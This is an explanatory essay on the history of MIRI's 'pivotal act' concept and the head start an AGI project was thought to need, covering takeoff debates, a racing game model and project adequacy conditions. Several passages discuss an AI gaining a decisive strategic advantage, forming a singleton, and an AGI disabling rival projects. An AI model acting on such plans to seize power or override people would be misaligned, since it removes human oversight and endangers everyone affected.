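# Why plans for a pivotal act needed one AGI project far ahead of the rest

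## What a pivotal act is and why it was proposed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Many AI safety researchers fear that such a system could pursue goals nobody meant to give it and kill everyone on Earth in the process. Much of their work therefore goes into alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, without catastrophic side effects. But one aligned AGI does not protect the world if a less careful project can build an unaligned one soon afterwards. One proposed solution is a pivotal act, which in most strategy debates means an action that uses the first aligned AGI to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic one. The idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and mainly from its co-founder Eliezer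 Yudkowsky.

### Why one safe AGI is not enough

Suppose a careful project (a company, a state programme or any other group trying to build AGI) finishes an AGI that does exactly what it should. It has a six-month lead, meaning that the next project needs six months to reach what the first can do now. If the first project uses its AGI only for harmless and useful things, the second will switch on its own system when the lead runs out, and everything will then depend on whether that system is aligned too. The same risk returns with a third project and a fourth.

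Yudkowsky made this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. He argues that weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He doesn't explain how he got that number, but his argument requires only that the count keeps rising. If the big players agreed to hold back, that would merely delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Building a system too weak to do harm would not help either, because it would not stop a competitor who catches up six months later.

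MIRI calls the time during which some actor could build an AGI that destroys humanity, and nothing reliably prevents it, the acute risk period. In its strategy, MIRI (2017) put ending this period ahead of every decision about what a good long-run future looks like, because its staff expected people who make irreversible choices under severe time pressure to make them catastrophically badly. The first AGI would therefore need to secure a stable period in which people could work out what they want, but would not have to bring about a good future itself. A "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed to secure that period, might be enough.

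The plan's standard of alignment is lower than the word may suggest. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he insists that the AGI be powerful enough to stop the other projects, because one that can't would leave the original problem unsolved.

### The definition, and why it is narrow

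Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website where he was assembling background reading on alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Most good deeds won't matter much after that long, so the definition roughly limits the term to actions that help humanity come through the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) with its future intact.

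The entry labels this a "guarded" definition, meaning that Yudkowsky asks readers not to stretch it. He expected that when a project proposed as important for AI safety turned out to matter less than hoped, its defenders would stretch the definition by looking for a chain of effects that made the project "relevant" after all.

One of his cases is an AI confined so tightly that it can output only formal proofs of theorems that people have chosen beforehand. A computer checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Nobody has found a way to save the world with that. The device would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, but mathematical progress has many other inputs, so this one would hardly change the odds of survival.

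In another case, a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and an applicant would rather write a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment because they are sure they can finish it. When asked how this relates to extinction, the applicant argues that unemployment could slow growth, slow growth could make countries more hostile, and hostility could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may hold, but Yudkowsky complains that almost any research can be justified this way, so a field that accepts such arguments will drift towards the work academics would have done anyway.

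The meaning of "pivotal" has also changed. It first covered any event that settled the outcome, including the destruction of the world. That made it nearly useless to ask how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world is probably far easier than saving it. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor rewrote the Arbital entry to match how researchers by then used the term in conversation. "Pivotal act" now refers only to good events. Bad ones are called "existential catastrophes", and the two together are called "astronomically significant events". Readers of older texts have to check which sense the writer meant.

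### What counts and what does not

In Arbital's most instructive example of a pivotal act, an AI's operators use it to speed up alignment research rather than to stop anyone from doing anything. The AI can design and build molecular machinery, but its makers have barred it from modelling human minds in detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as accurately as possible, at high speed. They then copy fifty researchers into computers, where the copies think 10,000 times faster than the originals and do about 27 years of work in a day. The researchers may still fail to solve alignment, but Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal because without it they would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, with no time to check their work.

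Human intelligence enhancement qualifies as a pivotal act if the smartest enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today. A very expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and works unreliably on people who are already very bright would not qualify. Yudkowsky considers a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to an IQ of at least 120 a borderline case. It would transform society, but it would mostly create more minds of a kind that already exists in large numbers.

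The example closest to the usual meaning of the term is a limited AI that prevents any hostile superintelligence from arising. Ideally, Yudkowsky says, it would do so only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. A unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would pursue a similar goal by political means, and he lists it as a borderline example.

Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal acts, though several of these would be major news. None of them resolves the alignment problem or changes who can build an AGI and when. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof by computer check in *Lean verification of the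 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Given this definition, AI designers have to ask whether there is a pivotal act for which they could build a much safer AI by leaving out various other abilities. Perfectly safe systems are easy to find, such as Google Maps or a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can do anything pivotal. By 2022 Yudkowsky had concluded that no "pivotal weak act" exists. He reasoned that if a weak AI were enough, people could probably do the job now without it. They cannot, because the rivals they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and do not want to be stopped. To illustrate the power required, he usually gave the example of destroying every GPU in the world, which he considered a mild overestimate and was not recommending.

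### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky compares this to a card game. A dealer turns over cards from a deck that contains a few aces and many other cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. The other cards are the lesser AI systems that companies build on the way, such as chess programs, trading software and voice assistants. The dealer continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the dealing.

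The comparison is aimed at a common reply to worries about AGI, that companies will build voice assistants instead because consumers want them. Companies may well build voice assistants first, but development will then continue to the next technology.

Simple arithmetic shows why so few events matter. If a shuffled deck holds R red aces and B black ones, the first ace to appear is red with probability R/(R + B). Adding or removing other cards doesn't change that probability, and neither does dealing one per cent faster or slower. A card matters only if it stops the game or changes the mix of aces. A joker that permanently kept all aces from appearing would be astronomically significant, but not necessarily good, because it would rule out the red aces too. A card that raised the red share from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, and this is the hoped-for effect of the fifty fast researchers.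 Raising the share from 50 to 51 per cent would be, in Yudkowsky's words, "highly desirable, but not pivotal".

No number separates those last two cases. In the comparison, the mix of cards also stays fixed during the deal, but in reality people might use a slower deal to turn some black aces red. Much of the later argument over the term is about this possibility.

### Disputes over the word

In practice, many people use "pivotal act" as shorthand for shutting down all other AGI projects. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Raemon suggested that this was because most readers had picked up the term from context after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and had never read the Arbital entry. Raemon objected in particular to people applying the term to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades.

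One reply pointed out that a delay can qualify as a pivotal act if it comes with a second step. If someone has a plan that will work as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last until the problem is solved. Another commenter's default version was to hold AGI back for ten years and solve alignment in that time. The commenter thought alignment would be easier once people knew what AGI looked like, but still too hard to solve within the lead of about six months that they credited to OpenAI.

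A critic in the same discussion wanted to drop the term altogether. The critic argued that it draws a sharp line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to look for heroic deeds, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence. Developers might also find that aligned systems perform better, in which case ordinary incentives would help make AI safe without a single decisive event. A defender answered that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate action. The defender considered precedents from other complex systems weak evidence because AGI is a new kind of event. The two disagreed more about whether small improvements add up than about the word itself. If they do add up, the narrow definition excludes most of what is worth doing; otherwise,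 it helps guard against plans that never end the acute risk period. Raemon took a middle position, arguing that people who reject the idea should stop using the word rather than dilute it, but should still have to explain how their own plans reach safety.

A later exchange was about whether an act that buys little time can count as pivotal. An essay on LessWrong described a limited AI that shields a group of enhanced, emulated humans from all outside competition. The newest members discover that their values have drifted from those of the others. Fearing that the rest will find out and remove them from power, they rush everyone into launching a far more powerful AI whose goals nobody has properly examined. According to the essay's original title, a pivotal act AI might not buy a lot of time. One reader objected that a pivotal act must, by definition, buy ample time. Another replied that Arbital's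 list includes emulating the fifty fast researchers, which neither saves the world nor guarantees success. Arbital's text supports the second reader, because its test is how much an act raises the chance of a good outcome, and buying time is only one way to raise it. The essay's writer changed the title anyway, so that it referred to shutting down competing projects. The writer had used "pivotal act" as shorthand for that and didn't want to imply that launching the AI had been a good thing.

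So an act can fit the shorthand but not the strict definition, or the reverse. Someone could shut down every rival and then waste the time or misuse the power, or could greatly improve humanity's chances without stopping any rivals. For the plan that MIRI's researchers had in mind, the two definitions mostly coincide, because a project that doesn't stop its rivals has to finish its task before they finish theirs.

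MIRI's *AGI Ruin* specifies that a pivotal act has to happen while the number of actors with AGI is "few or one". A careful project starts at a disadvantage, because a careless one skips the work that alignment requires. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* proposes that care adds at least 50 per cent or two years to a project, even when both sides have the same ideas and similar computing power. The careful project therefore needs a lead long enough to finish the extra alignment work and then perform the act before anyone else reaches AGI. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, which is built around a list from July 2017, puts the required lead at more than a year.

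## Before 2015: the first project was expected to outrun all others

MIRI's early plans assumed a very short takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. If an AI could improve itself from one level to the other within days or weeks, a project slightly ahead at the start would soon be too far ahead for the others to catch up. The plans therefore didn't include anything close to the lead of more than a year that MIRI's researchers later thought necessary.

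### The plan to build Friendly AI

Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence, and by "Friendly AI" he meant one that benefits people and does not harm them. The institute gave its mission on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

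The plan was slightly older than the institute. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that added intelligence to redesign itself again. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would exist before nanotechnology arrived, not to beat other AI projects. He considered nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out humanity.

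He wanted volunteers to develop the core software in the open and a whole industry to build on it, because he thought a private team would probably be too slow. He abandoned this plan within months of founding the institute because he now thought one project might be enough. In a note he added to the document, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources, and that a private research team would now design it.

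In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) suggested that the finished AI might develop nanotechnology safely and guide humanity through the transition. He thought it would probably then build or become a "Sysop", a superintelligence that works like an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. People could do what they liked with their own share of the matter, but killing or harming someone without their consent would be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. Some people objected that no truly Friendly AI would take so much power. Yudkowsky answered that people distrust concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI need not share this tendency.

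The card game that he later used to explain pivotal acts already appears in this document, as an argument for a single Sysop. Suppose that each seed AI instead took charge of its own community and followed its own idea of friendliness. Most of these AIs might be good, but sooner or later a black ace would turn up, in this case an aggressive AI that consumes everyone outside the other AIs' defences. If a community's defences were perfect, nobody could rescue people whose own rulers tortured them. A Sysop would have prevented both problems, so it would have served the purpose of a pivotal act. Unlike the minimal aligned AGI in MIRI's 2017 strategy, it would have stayed in charge afterwards.

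In 2001, Yudkowsky worried less about careless rivals than he did later, because he expected the work on Friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI. A project that skipped it would gain little, and differences in funding or talent would matter more. Arbital's later estimate of the time that care adds is far higher. He did make an exception in 2001 for a world with so much computing power that crude methods, such as evolving programs by trial and error, worked as well as careful design. A careless project would then finish first, and he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

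He also rejected a ban on AI. He argued, as he did two decades later in *AGI Ruin*, that computers would keep improving until weaker and weaker groups could build an AI, and eventually even a lone hacker in a basement. But his response in 2001 was to speed up Friendly AI.

The institute long expected to build this AI itself. In a 2011 video it hosted, Yudkowsky said that someone had to build a Friendly AI and that the institute would be the one to do it. Its official mission changed more quickly. From 2007 the mission included fostering a research community, and the 2010 version included developing the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. In 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, committed itself to implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence only "as necessary". Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had agreed on this wording with Yudkowsky as a compromise and hoped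 that MIRI would never have to build one. The programmer Wei Dai had argued against the whole plan since 2004, and he returned to the subject in 2025.

### How a small head start could grow

A company that invents a better engine does not become better at inventing engines. A seed AI would become better at inventing, because what it improves is its own intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, expressed this idea as an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

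dI/dt = O / R

Here dI/dt is the rate at which a system's intelligence grows. O, which Bostrom calls "optimization power", is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by skill. R, which he calls "recalcitrance", is the system's resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the system itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world, which supplies better chips and published research. At first people do nearly all the work. Once the system contributes more than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, each improvement speeds up the next.

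In one of Bostrom's examples, people working at a constant rate double the system's capability every 18 months, and resistance to further improvement falls in proportion as capability rises. At the crossover, the system's own work doubles the total effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. Bostrom offered these figures only as an illustration. He admitted that nobody knew how resistance behaves near the human level, but he considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. One reason was that a project could buy more computers. If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would pay for thousands of times as much computing power. If it needed a supercomputer, expansion would cost far more.

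The equation also suggests that getting far ahead early is difficult. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on competition, pointed out that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that others are improving about as fast as the project. A project that relies on this mechanism therefore gains most of its lead after the crossover.

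### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepted that AI could make the world economy grow much faster than it ever had, but he doubted that one project could keep the growth to itself. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in November and December 2008. MIRI published their posts as an e-book in 2013.

Yudkowsky imagined chip engineers whose minds ran on the chips they were designing. If the first doubling of speed took 18 months, the engineers would then think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling, and four and a half for the one after that. No ordinary firm has a feedback loop like this, so he didn't think their history could rule out an explosion inside one project. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could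 do things no ape can.

Hanson expected progress in AI to come from many small improvements made in many places, as in other fields. An isolated project would have to make all of these improvements itself, while its competitors could buy or copy one another's. Leaks would spread the improvements further. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster without any single village or factory taking over the world, though the pioneers had gained a great deal.

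Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from the same program. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb, but after a promising start it ran out of improvements. Yudkowsky concluded that its self-improvement had been too weak to sustain itself and that a better design might succeed. Hanson preferred Lenat's own explanation, that Eurisko knew too little. Lenat's next project, Cyc, employed people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. If an AI needs that much knowledge, a small isolated team will struggle to supply it.

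They also disagreed about whether AIs could trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky observed that AI researchers could not buy a standard body of machine knowledge and plug it into a new system, so he expected AIs with different designs to have little to exchange. Hanson replied that new technologies often begin in many incompatible forms and later converge, and that AIs that could share their knowledge would then beat those that couldn't.

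According to KatjaGrace, Hanson thought the dispute was about whether "architectural" innovations, meaning changes to the overall design with very large effects, were still to come in AI. In nine years of working in AI, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another, and he found that getting many details right mattered more. A project could perhaps keep one decisive insight secret, but thousands of details are harder to hide, and no one team is likely to find them all first. Neither man could show in 2008 which kind of progress would lead to AGI, and they ended the debate without agreement.

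### Bostrom's comparison of leads and takeoffs

Bostrom approached the same problem by asking whether a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. That depends partly on how long the first project's takeoff lasts compared with how far behind the second project is when the takeoff begins.

To estimate the usual gap, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country followed the first by about 49 months with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. The fusion bomb figure excludes a 1953 Soviet test of a less advanced design. The second country often benefited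 from espionage and public information, and just knowing that an invention worked encouraged others to try.

Bostrom concluded from this that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. But six state programmes that had to build rockets and bombs are weak evidence about software, and he acknowledged that gaps between software projects are hard to measure because companies release their products in instalments. He thought mathematical inventions might be a closer match. A mathematical discovery can stay secret for years. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978.

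He compared the gaps with three lengths of takeoff:

- A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks. The first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, so a lead of even a few months is enough.
- With a takeoff of moderate speed, the second project may or may not begin before the first has finished.
- A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades. Several projects will probably go through it together, and none is likely to gain an overwhelming lead.

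The second project can still lose if the two takeoffs overlap, because the gap between the projects can grow during takeoff. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. If the second project started six months late, the first would finish in month 12, while the second would not reach the crossover until month 15. The first project would then have three months to disable its rival.

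The lead could also shrink or grow for other reasons. Followers can copy a leader's ideas, and a government might seize the leading project or break it up as a monopoly. But a follower that falls too far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. One participant in KatjaGrace's reading group was unconvinced by Bostrom's claim that a rival watching closely might still need many months to switch to a better approach, and asked why a rival that had obtained the code couldn't just run it. Another participant replied that the code might depend on particular hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. These replies explain some delay, but they give no reason to expect one of many months.

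In the same guide, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection. He argued that a small group with a better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and can earn more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Another participant objected that such a team could steal resources, and would need to overpower only the major armies rather than the whole economy. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that states were more likely to confiscate the team's assets than to have their own stolen by it. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump in capability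 could produce a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

A project might also have the advantage and decline to use it. Bostrom thought the United States might have had a decisive military advantage between 1945, when it built the atomic bomb, and 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann argued for threatening or launching a first strike. The government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which it would have given up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union's opponents could have outvoted it. Bostrom expected an AI to be less hesitant than a government, because it might not share humans' aversion to risk or their scruples about how to reach a goal. An AI with a decisive advantage could establish what he calls a singleton, a single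 decision-making agency at the highest level that can solve every major global coordination problem. A singleton could be a democracy or a tyranny.

### How racing affects safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety the winner of a race to build the first AI would have given up. They modelled the race as a game between n teams and assumed that the first AI would be so powerful that every team would want to finish first.

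Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level, regardless of the precautions other teams took.

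A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

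If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1. Five fully hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 1 therefore choose a safety level of 0.2 and face an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

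If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the best team and the second-best. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to Δ below the leader's. That isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is Δ/e or less, where e is the enmity between teams, so the leader chooses that level. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster. It chooses complete safety only if the gap is at least e.

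With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it. When capabilities are public, this is because the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), which halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. But extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

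In this model, the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know their own or everyone's, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. At μ = 4, two fully hostile teams face no risk if they know nothing, 8 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 23 per cent if capabilities are public. But with less hostile teams and a small μ, as in the right half of the table, public knowledge is safer than private. The researchers suggested merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring technical approaches in which skimping on safety saves little time. They noted that secrecy can reduce the risk but also makes trust harder to build.

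In this model, a lead allows a team to be safer, but no team can plan to have one because capabilities are assigned at random. The game also ends when the first AI is built. If that AI works, no second team can cause a disaster a few months later, so the winner doesn't need a further act to stop its rivals.

The early plan to build Friendly AI treated leads in much the same way. In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed a "controlled ascent", in which programmers deliberately slow the AI's self-improvement to keep it safe. He advised a project with a shorter lead to make this ascent faster. The project could take only as much time for caution as its lead allowed, and takeoff was then expected to put it far ahead. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned this last step in a conversation with the institute's donor Jaan Tallinn (GiveWell 2011). He asked how likely a "hard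 takeoff" was to happen as the institute imagined, since its work would be relevant only if one did. If takeoff were gradual, a project would have to secure its lead in some other way.

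## 2015 to 2018: the plan is written down, with a lead of one to two years

By late 2017, MIRI's researchers no longer relied on takeoff alone to put the first project far enough ahead. They expected a careful project to need at least another year of alignment work after its AGI had become dangerous, so it would have to start with a long lead. They explained their reasoning in two documents. MIRI published one in a December 2017 fundraising appeal. Yudkowsky wrote the other in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like, and MIRI released it in 2022.

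### Backwards from a good future

MIRI started with the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, and repeated the question for each answer until it reached something people could already work on. This produced eight steps, each of which depends on the next:

1. People work out what the best possible long-run future is and bring it about.
2. To avoid deciding this in haste, they first have a stable period in which to gain knowledge and judgement.
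3. The stable period begins when someone ends the acute risk period.
4. They end it with a technology that reduces the risk.
5. They develop this technology with the help of AGI systems that carry out particular tasks.
6. These systems are minimal aligned AGIs, with only the capabilities the job requires.
7. The project that builds them is "strategically adequate" and has a technological edge (7a), and its developers understand in detail how their system works (7b).
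8. Leading researchers have steered towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI later changed the term "strategically adequate" to "operationally adequate". The term described a project with good security, trustworthy leaders, several other qualities, and a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety.

AGI is on the list because MIRI expected it to arrive before any of the technologies that could end the acute risk period. MIRI thought there were several such technologies but didn't name them. A project that could use its AGI safely might then automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks to develop one of them. The project could be anything from a small Silicon Valley start-up to a multinational collaboration, depending partly on how much early AGI systems would cost.

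Some readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", and thought MIRI was advising developers to do as little alignment work as possible. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explaining that developers should make alignment their top priority and over-engineer the system for safety. They should also keep its capabilities to a minimum, because each extra capability is another thing to align and can go wrong. A commenter asked whether a project with an unsolved safety problem could run its AGI at a scale too small for the problem to appear. The reply was that a project relying on this would probably be in a very bad position, since a good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than intended.

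A limited AGI isn't obviously easier to align than one with humanity's full values. Yudkowsky's example of a limited task is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. In the 2022 discussion of his *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, one commenter pointed out that the AGI would also have to avoid "undesirable side effects", and that this phrase contains a great deal of what people care about. The goals of a given agent might have a much shorter mathematical description. Yudkowsky replied that it would be far harder to work out what people want in situations unlike any they have known, using only data gathered while the AI is still weak enough to be safe. Another reply was that full alignment with human values would take longer than the few years, at most, that a project would have before someone else built a dangerous AGI.

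Under step 7b, developers should not only test their system carefully but also be able to explain what all its important computation is for, much as a security expert can explain why a program has no unforeseen holes. They should also reject any change that would make such an explanation impossible. MIRI doubted that developers could add this understanding at the end. It expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after they were built would take several extra years, so it did its own research on step 8.

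MIRI called the eight steps its "mainline" success scenario, meaning the most likely route to a good outcome. Bensinger said at least two people had mistaken them for MIRI's work plan, and explained that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. It had spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to hire around ten researchers and engineers over the next two years. It also believed that no existing project met all the conditions of step 7a, though it saw various ways that projects could come to meet them.

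Reasoning backwards from success can identify what success would probably require without showing how likely it is. Even the most likely route may be unlikely to work, and MIRI thought some resources should go to other routes. One reader also complained that MIRI had never explained why it gave up its older plan, in which the Friendly AI of 2001 would have stayed in charge permanently. The new plan began with a limited AGI and left the rest for later. The December text does contain two reasons for the change: extra capabilities make alignment harder, and people who settle the long-run future in a hurry are likely to get it wrong.

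### Six conditions for a project

Yudkowsky had sometimes complained that "there is no good guy group in AGI", meaning that researchers who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join. When a researcher asked him what would make such a group minimal, adequate and good, he named six conditions. For each he described several levels of performance, from "token" upwards, but he considered anything below "adequate" a failure.

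| Condition | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in command, including the whole board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may prepare to erase the disks in case it tries to release the AI to the public. |
| Research closure (keeping ideas, code and models from becoming public) | Everyone on the project agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what they need for their work. |
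| Strong operational security (protection against theft and espionage) | A major government cannot steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff pass something like a government security check, and the code runs on guarded computers with no outside connection. |
| Commitment to the common good | In the long run, the project aims at something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. In the short run, it puts avoiding harm to humanity ahead of ideas that merely seem good. |
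| Alignment mindset | The project treats building an AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it. Its technical leader can invent new alignment methods and has almost unlimited authority to use them. |
| Sufficient resources | The project can get things done two years before anyone else. |

Yudkowsky thought the alignment mindset was the hardest condition to meet, because people without it cannot recognise who has it. He believed that a project would essentially have to trust him or Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, with the technical work, though he didn't rule out Paul Christiano. He therefore warned that if someone persuaded another rich person, company or government to start a project, it would lack the mindset by default and become another dangerous competitor.

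The commitment to the common good matters so much because whoever commanded the first AGI would hold great power after the act. Yudkowsky expected the first aligned AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence and to need constant supervision. It could not defend itself against a superintelligence released by someone else, so its operators could not leave other AGI projects unrestricted. They could veto every later use of AGI, such as enhancing human intelligence or building a better AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that if they made a bad decision about who has rights, the result could plausibly be much worse than extinction. He was therefore asking for a concentration of power that many people would reject under any leadership.

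He gave the scale for resources five levels:

| Level | What the project has |
|---|---|
| Token | Enough money, computing power and good researchers to attract more donors and staff |
| Improving | Researchers comparable to those of Facebook's AI lab, and the ability to reach an unusual goal at least a year ahead of the general field, unless the AI company DeepMind decides to get there first |
| Adequate | A two-year lead over everyone, which competitors could not obviously close even if they concentrated on it |
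| Excellent | The position of the single major project that good researchers join, with no competitor that matches both its funding and its talent |
| Unrealistic | A global Manhattan Project with vastly more computing power and staff than anyone else, no rivals, and ten or more extra years for alignment |

In his summary of the six conditions, he requires only a lead of more than a year, while his scale puts an adequate lead at two years. He advised against trying to create the global project. He thought the attempt would produce a more dangerous competitor building unaligned AGI, and if that competitor did align its AGI, he feared what its likely commanders would do with it. He thought the US National Security Agency could reach the one-year level if it started at once. A commenter doubted this, arguing that the agency's managers can tell whether a phone tap works but not whether AI research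 is good.

He saw DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, as the obvious candidate for an adequate lead. He thought it might be possible to save the world if DeepMind formed a secret internal group with proper security, trustworthy command and the right mindset. He considered OpenAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory founded in 2015, further behind in several respects. With enough money, he would probably have founded a new organisation with the OpenAI researchers who passed a screening. A simple merger would not have helped, because a project with strict secrecy loses it by joining a project with loose secrecy.

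### Why the lead had to be longer than a year

In the scenario Yudkowsky considered most likely, the project would spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough for even a minimal pivotal act. The AGI would already be dangerous, because anyone who controlled the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world immediately. He gave no calculation for the one-year figure. In February 2017, Arbital had given more ordinary reasons for a delay: alignment takes extra code and testing, and a careful project cannot always use the fastest method.

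The requirement amounts to a simple inequality, although Yudkowsky did not write it this way:

A + E < L

Once the first project has an AGI that could destroy the world, it needs A months to align the AGI for the act and E months to carry the act out. Its lead over the least careful rival is L months. That rival won't stop to align its AGI when it reaches the same point, so the first project has to finish both tasks within L months.

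As an illustration, suppose A is 12 months, which is Yudkowsky's minimum, and E is 3 months. With a lead of 24 months, the project completes the act in month 15, nine months before the careless rival catches up. With a lead of 12 months, it finishes aligning its AGI just as the rival catches up, and completes the act three months too late.

Even a two-year lead may be too short, because 12 months is only the minimum for A. If alignment takes 24 months, a 24-month lead is not enough, no matter how quickly the project can act. MIRI expected delays of several years for most kinds of AGI, so a lead of one to two years makes sense only for a project that has already met steps 7b and 8 and chosen a design it understands. Keeping the AGI's capabilities to a minimum also shortens A.

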